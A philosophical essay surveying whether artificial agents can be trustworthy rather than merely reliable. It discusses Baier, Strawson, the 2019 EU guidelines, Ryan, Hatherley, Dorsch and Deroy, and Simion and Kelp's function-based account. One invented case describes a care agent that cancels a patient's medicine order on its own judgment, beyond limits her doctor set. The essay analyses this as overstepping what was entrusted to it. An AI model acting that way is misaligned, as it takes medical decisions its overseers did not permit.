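# Whether Artificial Agents Can Be Trustworthy, and How Their Trustworthiness Would Be Assessed

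## Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the property that makes it fitting to trust someone or something. People ascribe it to friends, doctors and banks, and increasingly to software. In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. Philosophers disagree on whether "trustworthy", when applied to software, can mean anything more than "reliable". Some hold that only a being with motives or responsibilities can be trustworthy. Others think that certain machines can be too, or that people's relation to them can be close enough to trust. The dispute is mostly about artificial agents, which are software or robots that take in information about their surroundings and act on those surroundings in pursuit of goals.

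Nearly all the older work on trust concerns people trusting people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses that case as its model, on the grounds that most philosophers would accept talk of trusting a government, a science or a robot only where such trust shares important features with trust between persons. The distinctions therefore come from human cases, so it helps to look at those first.

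### Trust and mere reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. The expectation can be quite weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers follow Richard Holton in holding that a person who relies on an event need only plan on the supposition that it will happen, and may even have doubts. In this sense, people can rely on almost anything, including an alarm clock, a bridge, the tide or a neighbour's habits. They can do so without thinking that it owes anyone that behaviour.

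Trust is narrower than reliance. Most philosophers take it to be reliance plus something further, but they disagree about what that is. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses two cases to show that reliance alone is not enough for trust. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month and return at seven in the evening. He relies on her to do the same next Monday, when he plans to burgle the house. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and he goes to the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on another person, but only Brendan trusts that person. The difference cannot lie in the quality of their evidence, since Stan's prediction may well be safer than Brendan's.

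Much of the modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from reliance by what people feel when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his regular walks. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but they could not have complained that he had let them down or betrayed them, because he did not take the walks for their sake and owed them no punctuality.

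Reliance can also outlast trust. In Baier's example, someone has put poison in the food at the local shop. Customers keep buying there, perhaps because they have nowhere else to go. Their trust is gone, but they still rely on a security guard to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. In practice, reliance and trust are often mixed. A customer may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him to want his customers unharmed.

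Baier's test is that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the later literature ignores the second half. This omission matters for machines because few people would seriously say that a program betrayed them, but it is much less obvious whether a program can let someone down rather than merely disappoint them. Some cases of trust also seem to carry no risk of betrayal. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, hoping that the trust will make him more responsible. If he does misuse it, they are hardly betrayed. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and some treat it as an exception to Baier's rule. The test is therefore better read as a description of the usual cases than as a strict definition.

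People usually trust someone to do something in particular, which makes trust a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. I can trust my dentist with my teeth but not with my savings. In Baier's version, A trusts B with a valued thing C. This makes it clearer than the more common formula does that someone who looks after a valued thing for another person usually has some discretion about how to do it, within limits. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. The babysitter may mean well and be an excellent painter, but she has still acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody had entrusted her with decorating the room.

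Discretion also explains why trust and supervision are in tension. A truster who checks every step leaves the trustee little room to go wrong, and enough checking replaces trust with control.

Kearns (2022) argues in *Contextual Trust* that trust has four places rather than three, so that A trusts B to do X in context C. He used to lend his car to an English friend who had recently obtained an American licence. The friend had passed his test in a quiet suburb, and then drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns now trusts him to drive alone in the neighbourhood but not in the city. One could instead include the context in the description of the task ("driving in the suburbs"), though Kearns resists this. The disagreement matters little for assessing an agent, because on either view, evidence that B does X well in one setting may be only weak evidence that B will do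 it well in another.

### The participant stance

Baier's contrast raises the question of why a person feels betrayed by one failure and only disappointed by another when the loss is the same. The most influential answer draws on *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), a lecture about free will that describes what Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. On this view, people react to the attitude that an action expresses. They demand some good will or regard from those they deal with, and they resent people who do not show it.

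These attitudes belong to what later writers call the participant stance, in which we treat someone as a person to hold responsible, resent or thank. Strawson contrasted it with an objective attitude, in which we treat the other person as something to manage, cure, train or just avoid. The objective attitude can include pity, fear and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that you can fight or negotiate with someone you regard wholly in this way, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him. He did not think the two attitudes always exclude each other. A nurse or a tired parent can see a normal adult as a problem to handle, though Strawson thought they could not do so for long.

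Holton used this contrast to define trust. On his account, to trust someone to do something is to rely on them from within the participant stance, which includes a readiness to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they do it. He imagines a rock climber who can take hold of either a rope or a partner's hand and judges the two equally safe. The climber who takes the hand is trusting the partner rather than only relying on the rope, although the prediction is the same in both cases.

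If Holton is right, trust differs from reliance in how the truster regards the trustee. Someone could then take the participant stance towards a rope or a talking program, much as people get angry at printers. A description of the truster's state of mind cannot settle whether the stance suits its object. Critics have raised related objections. A trustee may fail purely by accident, and then betrayal seems the wrong thing to feel even though the truster was ready to feel it. In an example from Katherine Hawley, a man regards his partner as a fully responsible person and counts on her to cook every evening, but dinner is not a matter of trust between them. I think these objections show that the participant stance is at most part of what distinguishes trust from reliance. Something about the trustee, or about what the trustee owes, has to make the readiness to feel betrayed appropriate.

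### An attitude, a property and two questions

Trust is an attitude of the truster, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, and each can occur without the other. Customers may trust a pharmacist who is untrustworthy because he secretly dilutes their medicines. They may also fail to trust a pharmacist who is honest and careful because they are prejudiced about where she comes from.

The first pharmacist's customers may have had good reason to trust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, because the trustee really is trustworthy. A clean shop, a valid licence and years without a complaint can justify trust in a pharmacist who does not deserve it. A survey of how much people trust a system therefore measures their attitude rather than its trustworthiness,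 and a system can score well by being pleasant to use.

The question "Is this thing trustworthy?" can be about an individual or a kind. When we ask whether a particular pharmacist is trustworthy, we take for granted that pharmacists can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. We can also ask whether a kind of thing can be either. Hatherley is supremely confident that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow, but sees no familiar sense in which he could be said to trust it. If the sun failed to rise, that would not show it to be untrustworthy, because untrustworthiness is a failing that only some kinds of things can have.

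Distrust is more than the absence of trust. I may decide not to rely on a colleague because she is overworked, and she will not mind, but if she learns that I distrust her for no good reason, she is likely to be hurt or angry. In many cases neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, and on some views this is true of every machine.

Strawson similarly distinguishes two kinds of excuse. Some pleas concern the act, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed". Someone who offers one asks the injured person not to resent this injury, but still treats the agent as someone who could be resented for another. Other pleas concern the agent, such as "he's only a child" or the plea that his mind is deranged. Someone who offers one of these asks the injured person to suspend the reactive attitudes themselves. Applied to trust, a plea about the act is evidence about whether someone who failed in a particular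 case is untrustworthy, whereas a plea about the agent means that the question of his trustworthiness doesn't arise, either temporarily or permanently.

Whether artificial agents can be trustworthy at all and whether a particular one is trustworthy are questions that call for different evidence. Inspection, testing and a long record can show how a particular device behaves. But however many correct doses a device dispenses, this record cannot show that it is the kind of thing that can be trustworthy, unless trustworthiness is just reliability, which is the point in dispute. Accepting that artificial agents can be trustworthy would not show that any of them are, and it would make it possible for the first time to call some of them untrustworthy in the full sense of the word.

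### Three families of account

What a thing would need to belong to that class depends on what trust adds to reliance. The answers can be sorted roughly into rational, affective and normative accounts, as Mark Ryan does in arguing that AI cannot be trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides them by whether the trustee's motive matters.

Rational accounts explain trust in terms of prediction and interest. The simplest hold that to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, and that a trustworthy person is one who is competent and willing, for whatever reason, to do the thing. These accounts do not separate trust from mere reliance. In Russell Hardin's richer version, the trustee is willing because he wants the relationship to continue and therefore counts the truster's interests among his own. The standard counterexample is an employer who treats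 the women on his staff well because he likes to have them around to daydream about. He has an interest in keeping the relationship and behaves predictably, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin said, in a passage that Hatherley quotes, that he would not in the usual sense trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. A good machine can therefore count as trustworthy on the simplest accounts, but may not on those that require the trustee to have interests of its own.

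Affective accounts explain trust in terms of the trustee's feelings or will. Baier holds that to trust someone is to rely on their good will rather than on their habits, fear or self-interest. This explains the Kant case, because his walks expressed no attitude towards the neighbours. But relying on good will seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good nature without trusting her. Karen Jones, who once defended such an account, came to think that "goodwill" is too broad to be informative if it covers every decent motive, and too demanding if it means personal liking. Affective accounts seem to be the hardest for artificial agents to satisfy, because they require a trustee that can care.

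Normative accounts start from an ambiguity in the word "expect". When I expect the bus to be late, I am making a prediction. When I expect my brother to repay a loan, I have a normative expectation, which means that I hold him to repaying it and can continue to do so after I stop believing that he will. Margaret Urban Walker bases her account of trust on normative expectations. In her view, a trustworthy person may act from good will, pride in a role, a sense of duty or even fear of penalties, provided that they do as they should. In other normative accounts, trusting someone involves ascribing to them an obligation or, in Hawley's case, a commitment that they have taken on or acquired. Kant had no obligation to walk at a fixed hour, so these accounts also correctly imply that his neighbours relied on him without trusting him.

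Normative accounts have difficulty specifying when such an expectation is appropriate. Even an actual commitment may not settle the question. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their standing duty to save officers first, since the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept to their duty, and he felt betrayed. On normative accounts, an artificial agent might not need a special kind of motive, but someone must still explain how it could have an obligation, or what could substitute for one.

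No family of accounts of trust has won general agreement, and some philosophers conclude that trust takes several forms that no single account covers. Anyone judging whether an artificial agent can be trustworthy should therefore say which account they are using.

### A dispenser, a care agent and a supply network

The following three invented cases illustrate these questions. All involve Ruth, a seventy-eight-year-old patient who lives alone and needs several medicines at fixed times.

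Ruth's pill dispenser, which her pharmacist fills once a week, releases fixed doses on a schedule. The manufacturer can write down and check every rule the device follows, which makes it a simple agent. If it sticks one morning and Ruth misses a dose, she may be angry with the manufacturer or the pharmacist, but it would be odd for her to resent the dispenser.

The care agent is a program built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can produce text and, when connected to other software, carry out multi-step tasks. It reads Ruth's messages and prescriptions, orders her medicines and reschedules her doses. Her doctor allows it to shift a dose by up to two hours and reorder medicines she already takes, but not to add a drug, stop one or change an amount. Within those limits, nobody approves its decisions in advance. Suppose it correctly concludes that one of her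 tablets no longer helps her, and cancels the order. Although this serves her health, the agent has gone beyond what was entrusted to it, much as Baier's babysitter did with the purple paint. The accounts differ on whether to call the agent "untrustworthy" or only "badly designed".

Ruth's medicine is delivered to her door by a supply network in which the pharmacy, a wholesaler and a courier each run their own artificial agents. These agents exchange messages to place orders, divide scarce stock and plan routes. Ruth has never heard of most of these firms. She counts on the tablets arriving by Thursday, but she doesn't count on any particular agent to deliver them. One week the wholesaler's agent fills a hospital's order first, and the courier's agent holds a van until it is full. The tablets come four days late, although each agent has done exactly what its firm set it to do.

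## The argument that artificial agents can only be reliable

Affective accounts ask for a trustee that can care, and normative accounts for one that can have obligations or commitments. People who deny that machines can be trustworthy usually think that machines fail on both counts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be trustworthy, a trustee must be able to act from goodwill towards the truster, or be answerable for letting the truster down.
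2. No artificial agent can do either.
3. So no artificial agent is trustworthy or untrustworthy. It is only reliable or unreliable.

An agent is answerable if others can properly demand a justification from it and it can respond to the demand. The first premise concerns what a trustee is able to do, so a doctor who dislikes her patient still satisfies it. The premise also has to hold for untrustworthiness. Otherwise Ruth's pill dispenser, which can neither care nor answer, would count as untrustworthy, whereas sceptics think it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

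### The guidelines of 2019

Talk of trustworthy machines predates AI policy. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) traces "trustworthy computing" to *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report of the US National Academies. But the sceptics' main target is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set seven requirements, which cover people's agency and their oversight of the system, its robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness (including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination), the good of society and the environment, and accountability. Robustness includes accuracy, security and a fallback plan. Accountability includes audits and a way for people to obtain redress. In 2020 the Commission's expert group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers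 and users of AI.

Only some of this describes a machine, since software can be accurate but only a firm can offer redress or open its business model to inspection. None of the seven requirements mentions goodwill, so "trustworthy AI" could be read as shorthand for well-made software used by well-run organisations. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that the text does not allow this reading, because the guidelines list the technology itself among the things that should be trustworthy, along with the organisations behind it and the wider social system. The guidelines do concede that people do not usually describe machines this way.

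Within days of publication, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an article partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that machines are not trustworthy because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that if an untrustworthy corporation or government gets good, robust AI, it will only behave unethically more effectively.

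Metzinger also objected to the phrase on political grounds, arguing that it serves to develop future markets and decorate an investment strategy. In slides from March 2019, he counted 23 company representatives and only 4 philosophers among the group's 52 experts (Metzinger 2019). Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, rightly separates this political objection from the conceptual one. Industry could have promoted the phrase for its own ends even if machines can be trustworthy, and a committee of only philosophers could still have chosen a confused phrase.

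Metzinger asserts his objection to the concept more than he argues for it. His text also seems inconsistent, since it reserves untrustworthiness for humans and then speaks of an untrustworthy corporation. He still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. In 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, repeated the conceptual objection in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, but called the emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

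The phrase "trustworthy AI" remains in use despite these objections. According to the EC Library, the European AI Office "supports the development and use of trustworthy AI". *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) finds that the guidelines also strongly influenced how researchers later measured trustworthiness, whatever those researchers thought of the concept.

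### How Ryan and Hatherley argue for it

Ryan supplies much of the argument that Metzinger leaves out. He breaks trust down into five components: the truster has confidence in the trustee, believes the trustee is competent, is vulnerable to what the trustee does, may feel betrayed if the trustee fails, and expects the trustee to act from a certain kind of motive. Ryan grants that AI can satisfy the first three. Passengers in a driverless car may be confident that it will get them home, it may be able to do so, and they will be vulnerable if it can't. But he denies that AI can betray anyone or have the right motive.

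Since rational accounts require neither, AI can fully satisfy them, but Ryan concludes that they are not accounts of trust. His main example, taken from Nancy Potter, is a variant of the sexist employer, who this time treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The employer could disappoint women who know this, but he couldn't betray them, because they never trusted him. Ryan adds a point from Onora O'Neill: competent people with the same evidence should come to agree on how reliable someone is, but need not agree on whether to trust him. People also sign peace treaties with those who have broken earlier ones.

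The employer example is weaker evidence about machines than about people. The women don't trust the employer because they know his motive is a poor one, but the pill dispenser has no motive. Ryan therefore needs a further reason to conclude that lacking a motive also rules out trust, and he appeals to the feeling of betrayal. When his computer won't start, the lift is out of order or his dog tears up the couch, he feels at most disappointed rather than betrayed.

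Herman Tavani offers a harder case. He imagines a driverless car with a humanlike robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot, which refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital fast. Tavani feels let down, though he admits that it would be unfair to speak of betrayal, because the robot's program left it no choice. Ryan argues that this is only disappointment, because only full moral agents can betray. But Baier's test also covered being let down, and Ryan's reason for thinking that machines cannot betray people does not show that they cannot let people down.

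Ryan argues more directly that AI fails the conditions set by the other two families of accounts. On affective accounts, the trustee must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. In Ryan's view, a machine feels nothing, even if programmers give it goals and imitations of emotional reactions, so nothing it does matters to it. On normative accounts, the trustee must understand what others expect, be free to refuse for a good reason, and be a fit subject of blame. For example, if a friend asks me to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, I should break his trust and call the police. Ryan holds that AI cannot be responsible for such a choice. He considers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, which leaves open whether the second premise also holds for more autonomous agents.

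Hatherley reaches the same conclusion about medical AI and explains why it might matter to patients. If a system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to defer to it. Patients will then depend on something they cannot trust for the decisions that matter most, even if they still see a doctor and their treatment improves.

His argument also has an affective and a normative part. AI has no motives, so it has no goodwill towards patients and does not care about their interests. And people who know they are being trusted to do something normally acquire an obligation to do it, at least when the request is sensible. A dermatologist acquires no obligation to take out a friend's wisdom teeth. If a system misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and Hatherley thinks it would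 be misguided to blame the system. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the fact that someone else can be blamed, because when a surgeon operates carelessly in a badly run hospital, both are to blame. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a machine cannot be blameworthy, whether or not anyone else is.

### What the word may do

Sceptics also worry that the term "trustworthy AI" humanises machines. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that the term adds to a pervasive tendency to think of AI in human terms, which distorts people's understanding of what AI is and can do. Ryan fears that people who speak of trusting AI will deceive themselves about its capacities.

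The other worry is that calling a machine trustworthy moves responsibility away from the people who make and use it. Andreas Matthias argues that no one has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for everything it does. Ryan thinks this conclusion would suit the makers. If a fault in a driverless car's decision-making caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to use the car's autonomy as an excuse, and a manufacturer that could do so would have less reason to test its cars carefully. Freiman reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson compares AI firms with other institutions, which are also complex and autonomous but remain accountable, often because they keep records of who did what and why.

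These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but they support neither premise of the argument, because a description can be true even if it misleads people or gives a firm an excuse. The reasons are also claims about how readers and courts will react, which Ryan illustrates with examples but does not measure.

People also speak of trusting machines outside policy documents. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) reports a survey that asked Africans what trust meant to them, in a question that did not mention AI. In 99 answers the trustee was some sort of entity, and only 29 limited it to humans. Others wrote "human or machine" or "whomever or whatever". Other parts of the questionnaire dealt with AI and may have prompted respondents to think of machines, and usage cannot settle whether the word should apply to them. But Ryan's and Hatherley's proposal to say "reliable AI" instead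 would have to change ordinary usage as well as the language of EU policy.

### Whether reliability is enough

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that even if the sceptics are right, people who depend on machines are not missing anything they need. They treat trustworthiness as reliability plus moral rationality, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they hold that a rule guides an agent as a norm only if the agent either feels its pull or understands it as a norm. Today's AI does neither, in their view, so it can comply with moral rules without being morally rational.

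They define reliability as consistent competence. A reliable system succeeds at its task and would also succeed if the circumstances were different in relevant ways. They think this requires the system to monitor its own performance to some degree. It takes its decisions as input, compares them with an internal model of how it has been performing, and uses the result to correct what it does next. Psychologists call the corresponding ability in people and animals procedural metacognition, and many machine-learning systems already have a rough analogue of it.

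Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores telephone reports of child mistreatment. The score predicts how likely child welfare services are to become involved with the family in the long term. An investigation is mandatory if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise a human screener decides, and she needs to know when the score is wrong. If a morally perfect person replaced the tool, that person's conscience would not help the screener judge whether a particular score was accurate. If the tool felt emotions and reported that fear had led it to a score of 15 out of 20, the screener would have to guess what it was afraid of. A second number expressing the system's confidence would help her more, with an explanation such as a parent's recent drug charge. Dorsch and Deroy cite experiments in which such numbers helped people judge when to rely on a system.

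This is persuasive about what the screener needs, but the proposal conflates two measures. Dorsch and Deroy suggest, among other numbers, the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R). P is precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and R is recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. A tool with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of about 0.69. That figure summarises the tool's results on a whole set of test cases, so it is the same for every telephone call and can't help the screener decide which score to doubt. For that she needs a probability for the individual case, which Dorsch and Deroy also mention, and someone has to check that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence come true about 80 per cent of the time.

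Dorsch and Deroy themselves set a more serious limit on their claim, which covers only machine-learning systems that can be checked against a ground truth, meaning a set of correct answers. They explain what trust does elsewhere with the example of someone who lets a partner cut their hair for the first time. The partner has no record as a hairdresser and so cannot count as reliable at it, but will be careful out of respect for the other person's feelings. The partner's trustworthiness makes up for the lack of evidence that they can do the task well. Dorsch and Deroy think that this evidence need not be missing for a well-tested tool, and that using one on tasks it was not trained for would be bad engineering.

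Even the screening tool does not fit this description perfectly, since later involvement of child welfare services is not the same as harm to a child. Ruth's care agent fits it much less well. Her messages will contain combinations of symptoms, medicines and travel plans that nobody tested, and the agent's job includes dealing with them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) similarly argues that when agents plan and act over long periods with little human oversight, competence at the task is no longer sufficient evidence that people can leave consequential decisions to them. Dorsch and Deroy's case is therefore strongest for tools with a narrow task and little discretion, which people are also least tempted to call trustworthy in any richer sense.

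### An official, a company and a guide dog

The first premise may be too demanding even for people. A benefits official might feel nothing for the people whose claims she handles, but decide every claim with care because that is her job. Claimants can surely trust her. She would be a counterexample if trustworthiness required goodwill, which is why the premise allows answerability as an alternative. The sceptic can say that she is answerable because she understands what she owes the claimants, can explain a refusal, and deserves blame if she carelessly loses a file.

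This is a good reply, but if a cold official can be trustworthy, it is no longer enough to point out that machines feel nothing. The sceptic must also show that something without feelings cannot be answerable. Dorsch and Deroy argue that AI cannot be, because the purpose of blame is to shape the conscience of the person blamed, and AI has no emotional or social self for blame to affect.

A company has no conscience either, at least not apart from those of its staff, yet people trust and resent companies. Ryan considers whether trust in a company is only a complicated form of trust in its staff, or whether the company itself has commitments to its customers. He argues that neither explanation shows that AI can be trusted. Buyers on eBay trust the company to deal with fraud, but only rely on its algorithms to show them suitable products.

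Trust in companies is compatible with the premise if it is really trust in their staff. But if a company can itself be answerable, the sceptic has to say what it has that software lacks. The natural answer is that a company contains people who can read a complaint, explain what happened and change how the company behaves. That answer excludes software, but it makes answerability depend on how an organisation works rather than on whether the trustee has feelings of its own. Hatherley avoids the difficulty by setting trust in institutions aside.

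The guide dog raises the opposite problem, because it may care about its owner but cannot justify what it does. Freiman reports that Braun, Bleher and Hummel use guide dogs, along with prostheses and institutions, as counterexamples to the view that only people can be objects of trust. A sceptic could treat the guide dog like Ryan's couch-destroying pet and say that the owner relies on the dog but trusts its trainers. That kind of account sounds right for a prosthesis, just as someone who crosses a bridge might be said to trust its builders, but it sounds forced for an animal that has worked with the same person every day for years.

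The sceptic's better reply is to accept that a dog can be trustworthy. Its attachment to its owner may be a simple form of goodwill, and Gibbard thinks that dogs follow norms in a limited sense, because their emotions move them to keep to certain patterns of behaviour with one another. Dorsch and Deroy accordingly place animals between people and machines that merely follow rules. A sceptic who accepts this can still deny that the pill dispenser and the care agent can be trustworthy, but must give up Metzinger's claim that only humans can be, and must say how much of an emotional life trustworthiness requires.

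### Exclusion or collapse

The replies save the first premise, but they leave anyone who wants to call a machine trustworthy with a dilemma. If trustworthiness requires a conscience, or a grasp of reasons like a person's, then only full agents, and perhaps dogs and companies, can have it, and we can't use the word to tell a good care agent from a bad one. If we relax the requirements until some machines can meet them, trustworthiness seems to mean no more than reliability.

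Dorsch and Deroy show how the collapse happens in the case of accountability. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the screening tool tends to raise its score with each report. If it learned not to, the only change would be better predictions, which "more reliable" fully describes. Saying that the tool had corrected a moral mistake, and was to that extent accountable, would add nothing. They propose that scientists and policymakers speak of trustworthiness only where it means something more than reliability.

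Engineers might answer that they already distinguish trustworthiness from reliability. The 2026 paper on agents in critical systems lists safety, robustness, interpretability, accountability and security, and a system can be very accurate while lacking several of these. But "trustworthy" is then mostly a name for a longer list of desirable features. A sceptic can accept every item and reply that a system that fails under attack was never very reliable, and that accountability belongs to the people in charge of the system.

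Much of this argument depends on what "reliable" means. In a weak sense, a thing is reliable if it does what people predict, as Jane does for the burglar. Ruth's care agent would be just as predictable if it cancelled every tablet it judged useless. Anyone who called it unreliable would be appealing to what it was supposed to do. Dorsch and Deroy's notion of competence also includes such a standard, since a thing can be competent only if it has a task at which it could fail. Escaping the dilemma would require showing that this standard can be the agent's own obligation, perhaps one that comes with its function, and not just a specification that its makers failed to meet.

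## Trustworthiness as meeting the obligations of a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, base their account of trustworthy AI on the idea that a machine's function can give it obligations. They hold that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet those obligations. On their account, it doesn't need goodwill or any understanding of what others expect of it. Four philosophers published commentaries on the paper, and Simion and Kelp replied in December 2024 in *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators*.

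### Obligations, degrees and thresholds

The account applies to people as well as machines. Someone is maximally trustworthy with regard to doing X if and only if they have a maximally strong disposition to fulfil their obligations to do X. Hardly anyone gets near that maximum, but the closer someone is to it, the more trustworthy they are with regard to X.

Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, spell out what makes a disposition strong. A disposition shows itself when something triggers it, as a glass breaks when someone drops it, and the more probable this is in suitable conditions, the stronger the disposition. Here the trigger is the obligation, so a person's trustworthiness with regard to X rises with a conditional probability:

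P(they do X | they have an obligation to do X, and conditions are suitable)

Suppose George washes the dishes when he ought to, except when the Eurovision final is on or he has nearly finished a book. Ann skips them only for the Eurovision final. Ann is therefore more trustworthy than George about the dishes. Evenings when neither has to wash up don't count for or against either of them.

Someone is trustworthy outright if they are trustworthy enough for the context. Ann might be trustworthy enough to wash dishes at home as a teenager, but not to do it professionally. The same is true of devices. If Ruth's pill dispenser has a 0.999 probability of releasing each dose when it is due, and she takes three doses a day, it will miss about one a year. That may be enough to call it trustworthy if the pills are vitamins, but not if they keep her heart in rhythm.

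People also call a babysitter or a doctor trustworthy, which covers many tasks at once. The context determines which tasks matter, such as diagnosing and prescribing, and how strong the disposition must be for each. A doctor's patients and the people who run her hospital may have different tasks in mind, so "she is a trustworthy doctor" can be true in one conversation and false in the other.

On this account, trustworthiness does not depend on motive, and the obligations need not be moral. Simion and Willard-Kyle accept that a professional thief can be maximally trustworthy about supplying stolen goods as contracted. But there must be an obligation. Kant had none to take his walks, so the question of whether he was trustworthy about them does not arise.

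### How a machine can have an obligation

Simion and Kelp argue that machines can meet this condition because functions come with norms. A heart's function is to pump blood. It ought to beat at a certain rate, and when it does so while normally connected to arteries and veins, it ought to pump blood. We can say that a heart is malfunctioning without supposing that it intends anything.

Artefacts can acquire functions in two ways. A thing's design function is what its designer meant it to do, so a flying machine that never left the ground still had the design function of flying. A thing's etiological function is what earlier things of its type did that was beneficial and helps explain why the type still exists. Hearts, for example, exist today partly because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood. A kitchen knife has both kinds of function, since its designer meant it to cut and people still make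 knives because earlier ones cut.

Etiological norms and design norms usually coincide. When they differ, the etiological norms override the design norms, because what matters most about a thing with a function is that it reliably fulfils that function. Design norms also tend to change accordingly, because designers who discover a more reliable way for a type of thing to do its job build it into the next generation.

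Simion and Kelp appeal to etiological functions to avoid a problem with a simpler proposal. Katherine Hawley holds that to be trustworthy is to avoid unfulfilled commitments, whatever one's motives. One could extend this to AI by treating a system's design as its list of commitments. But suppose the designers of a cancer-detection system never equipped it to recognise the simplest tumours, or even included code that makes it crash when it encounters one. On this view, the system would fulfil all its commitments and count as no less trustworthy than one that finds those tumours. Saying that it takes on further commitments by being a cancer detector doesn't help, because nobody designed that general kind. But the kind has a history. Cancer detectors persist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that can't is breaching an obligation even if it works exactly as designed.

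### What is wrong with lists

Official frameworks such as the European guidelines usually explain trustworthy AI by listing desirable features. Simion and Kelp object that such a list, even if it sorted every system correctly, would not explain why a system is trustworthy. A reader cannot tell from the list why explainability belongs on it or whether transparency does too, and may misjudge systems unlike those it was written for. The lists also ignore the difference between trustworthiness and reliability.

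On the function-based account, a feature is part of what makes a given type of system trustworthy if the system needs it to meet its obligations. Credit-scoring software should be explainable, because people who are refused mortgages need to know why in order to improve their scores. A cancer detector need not be very explainable to patients, because most would understand little about how it works even with a detailed explanation.

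The right features plausibly vary with the job. But applicants' needs don't show why credit-scoring software persists. If lenders kept buying it only because it reduced defaults, its history and design might not oblige it to explain refusals or to be fair, however badly applicants needed it to. The account can justify the items on the usual lists only by showing that each contributed to the type's success or that the designers intended it, and nobody has shown this for most items.

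### The dispenser and the care agent

The pill dispenser is an easy case. Its manufacturer designed it to release set doses on a schedule, and people presumably keep buying dispensers because earlier ones helped patients take their pills on time. If it sticks and Ruth misses a dose, it has failed to meet an obligation of its own, whatever the manufacturer may also owe her. It has not failed if the pharmacist loads the wrong tablets, because conditions are then no longer normal.

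Now suppose the manufacturer releases a model that locks when the owner's subscription lapses. Ruth's bank card expires and the pills stay inside. The device has done what its designers wanted, but it is untrustworthy because dispensers persist by delivering pills on time, and that etiological norm takes precedence over the designers' intentions.

The care agent is a harder case because it has so little history. If its makers designed it to stay within the doctor's limits, it breaches a design norm by cancelling the useless tablet, even though this helps Ruth. If they never built those limits in, cancelling the tablet breaches a norm only if earlier care agents survived partly because they respected such limits. The first care agents have no predecessors, so they have only design functions, and the problem of bad design returns. A new agent might inherit the history of an older type, such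 as pharmacy software, but Simion and Kelp give no rule for deciding which type a new system belongs to.

### Four commentaries and the replies

A cancer detector has what Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, calls a representational function, which means that its job is to get something right about the world. He points out that most AI does not have this kind of function. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode is meant to write useful code, and YouTube's recommender system is meant to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. If all functions create obligations that matter for trustworthiness, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching as well as it can, even though it has a record of leading them to conspiracy videos. Carter calls this result a "non-starter". If only representational functions create such obligations, the recommender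 is not trustworthy, which Carter thinks is the right result, but neither is AlphaCode or most other AI. He worries that the account would then overpredict untrustworthiness. Strictly speaking, systems without a relevant obligation would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, but this is little better, since AlphaCode would still not count as trustworthy.

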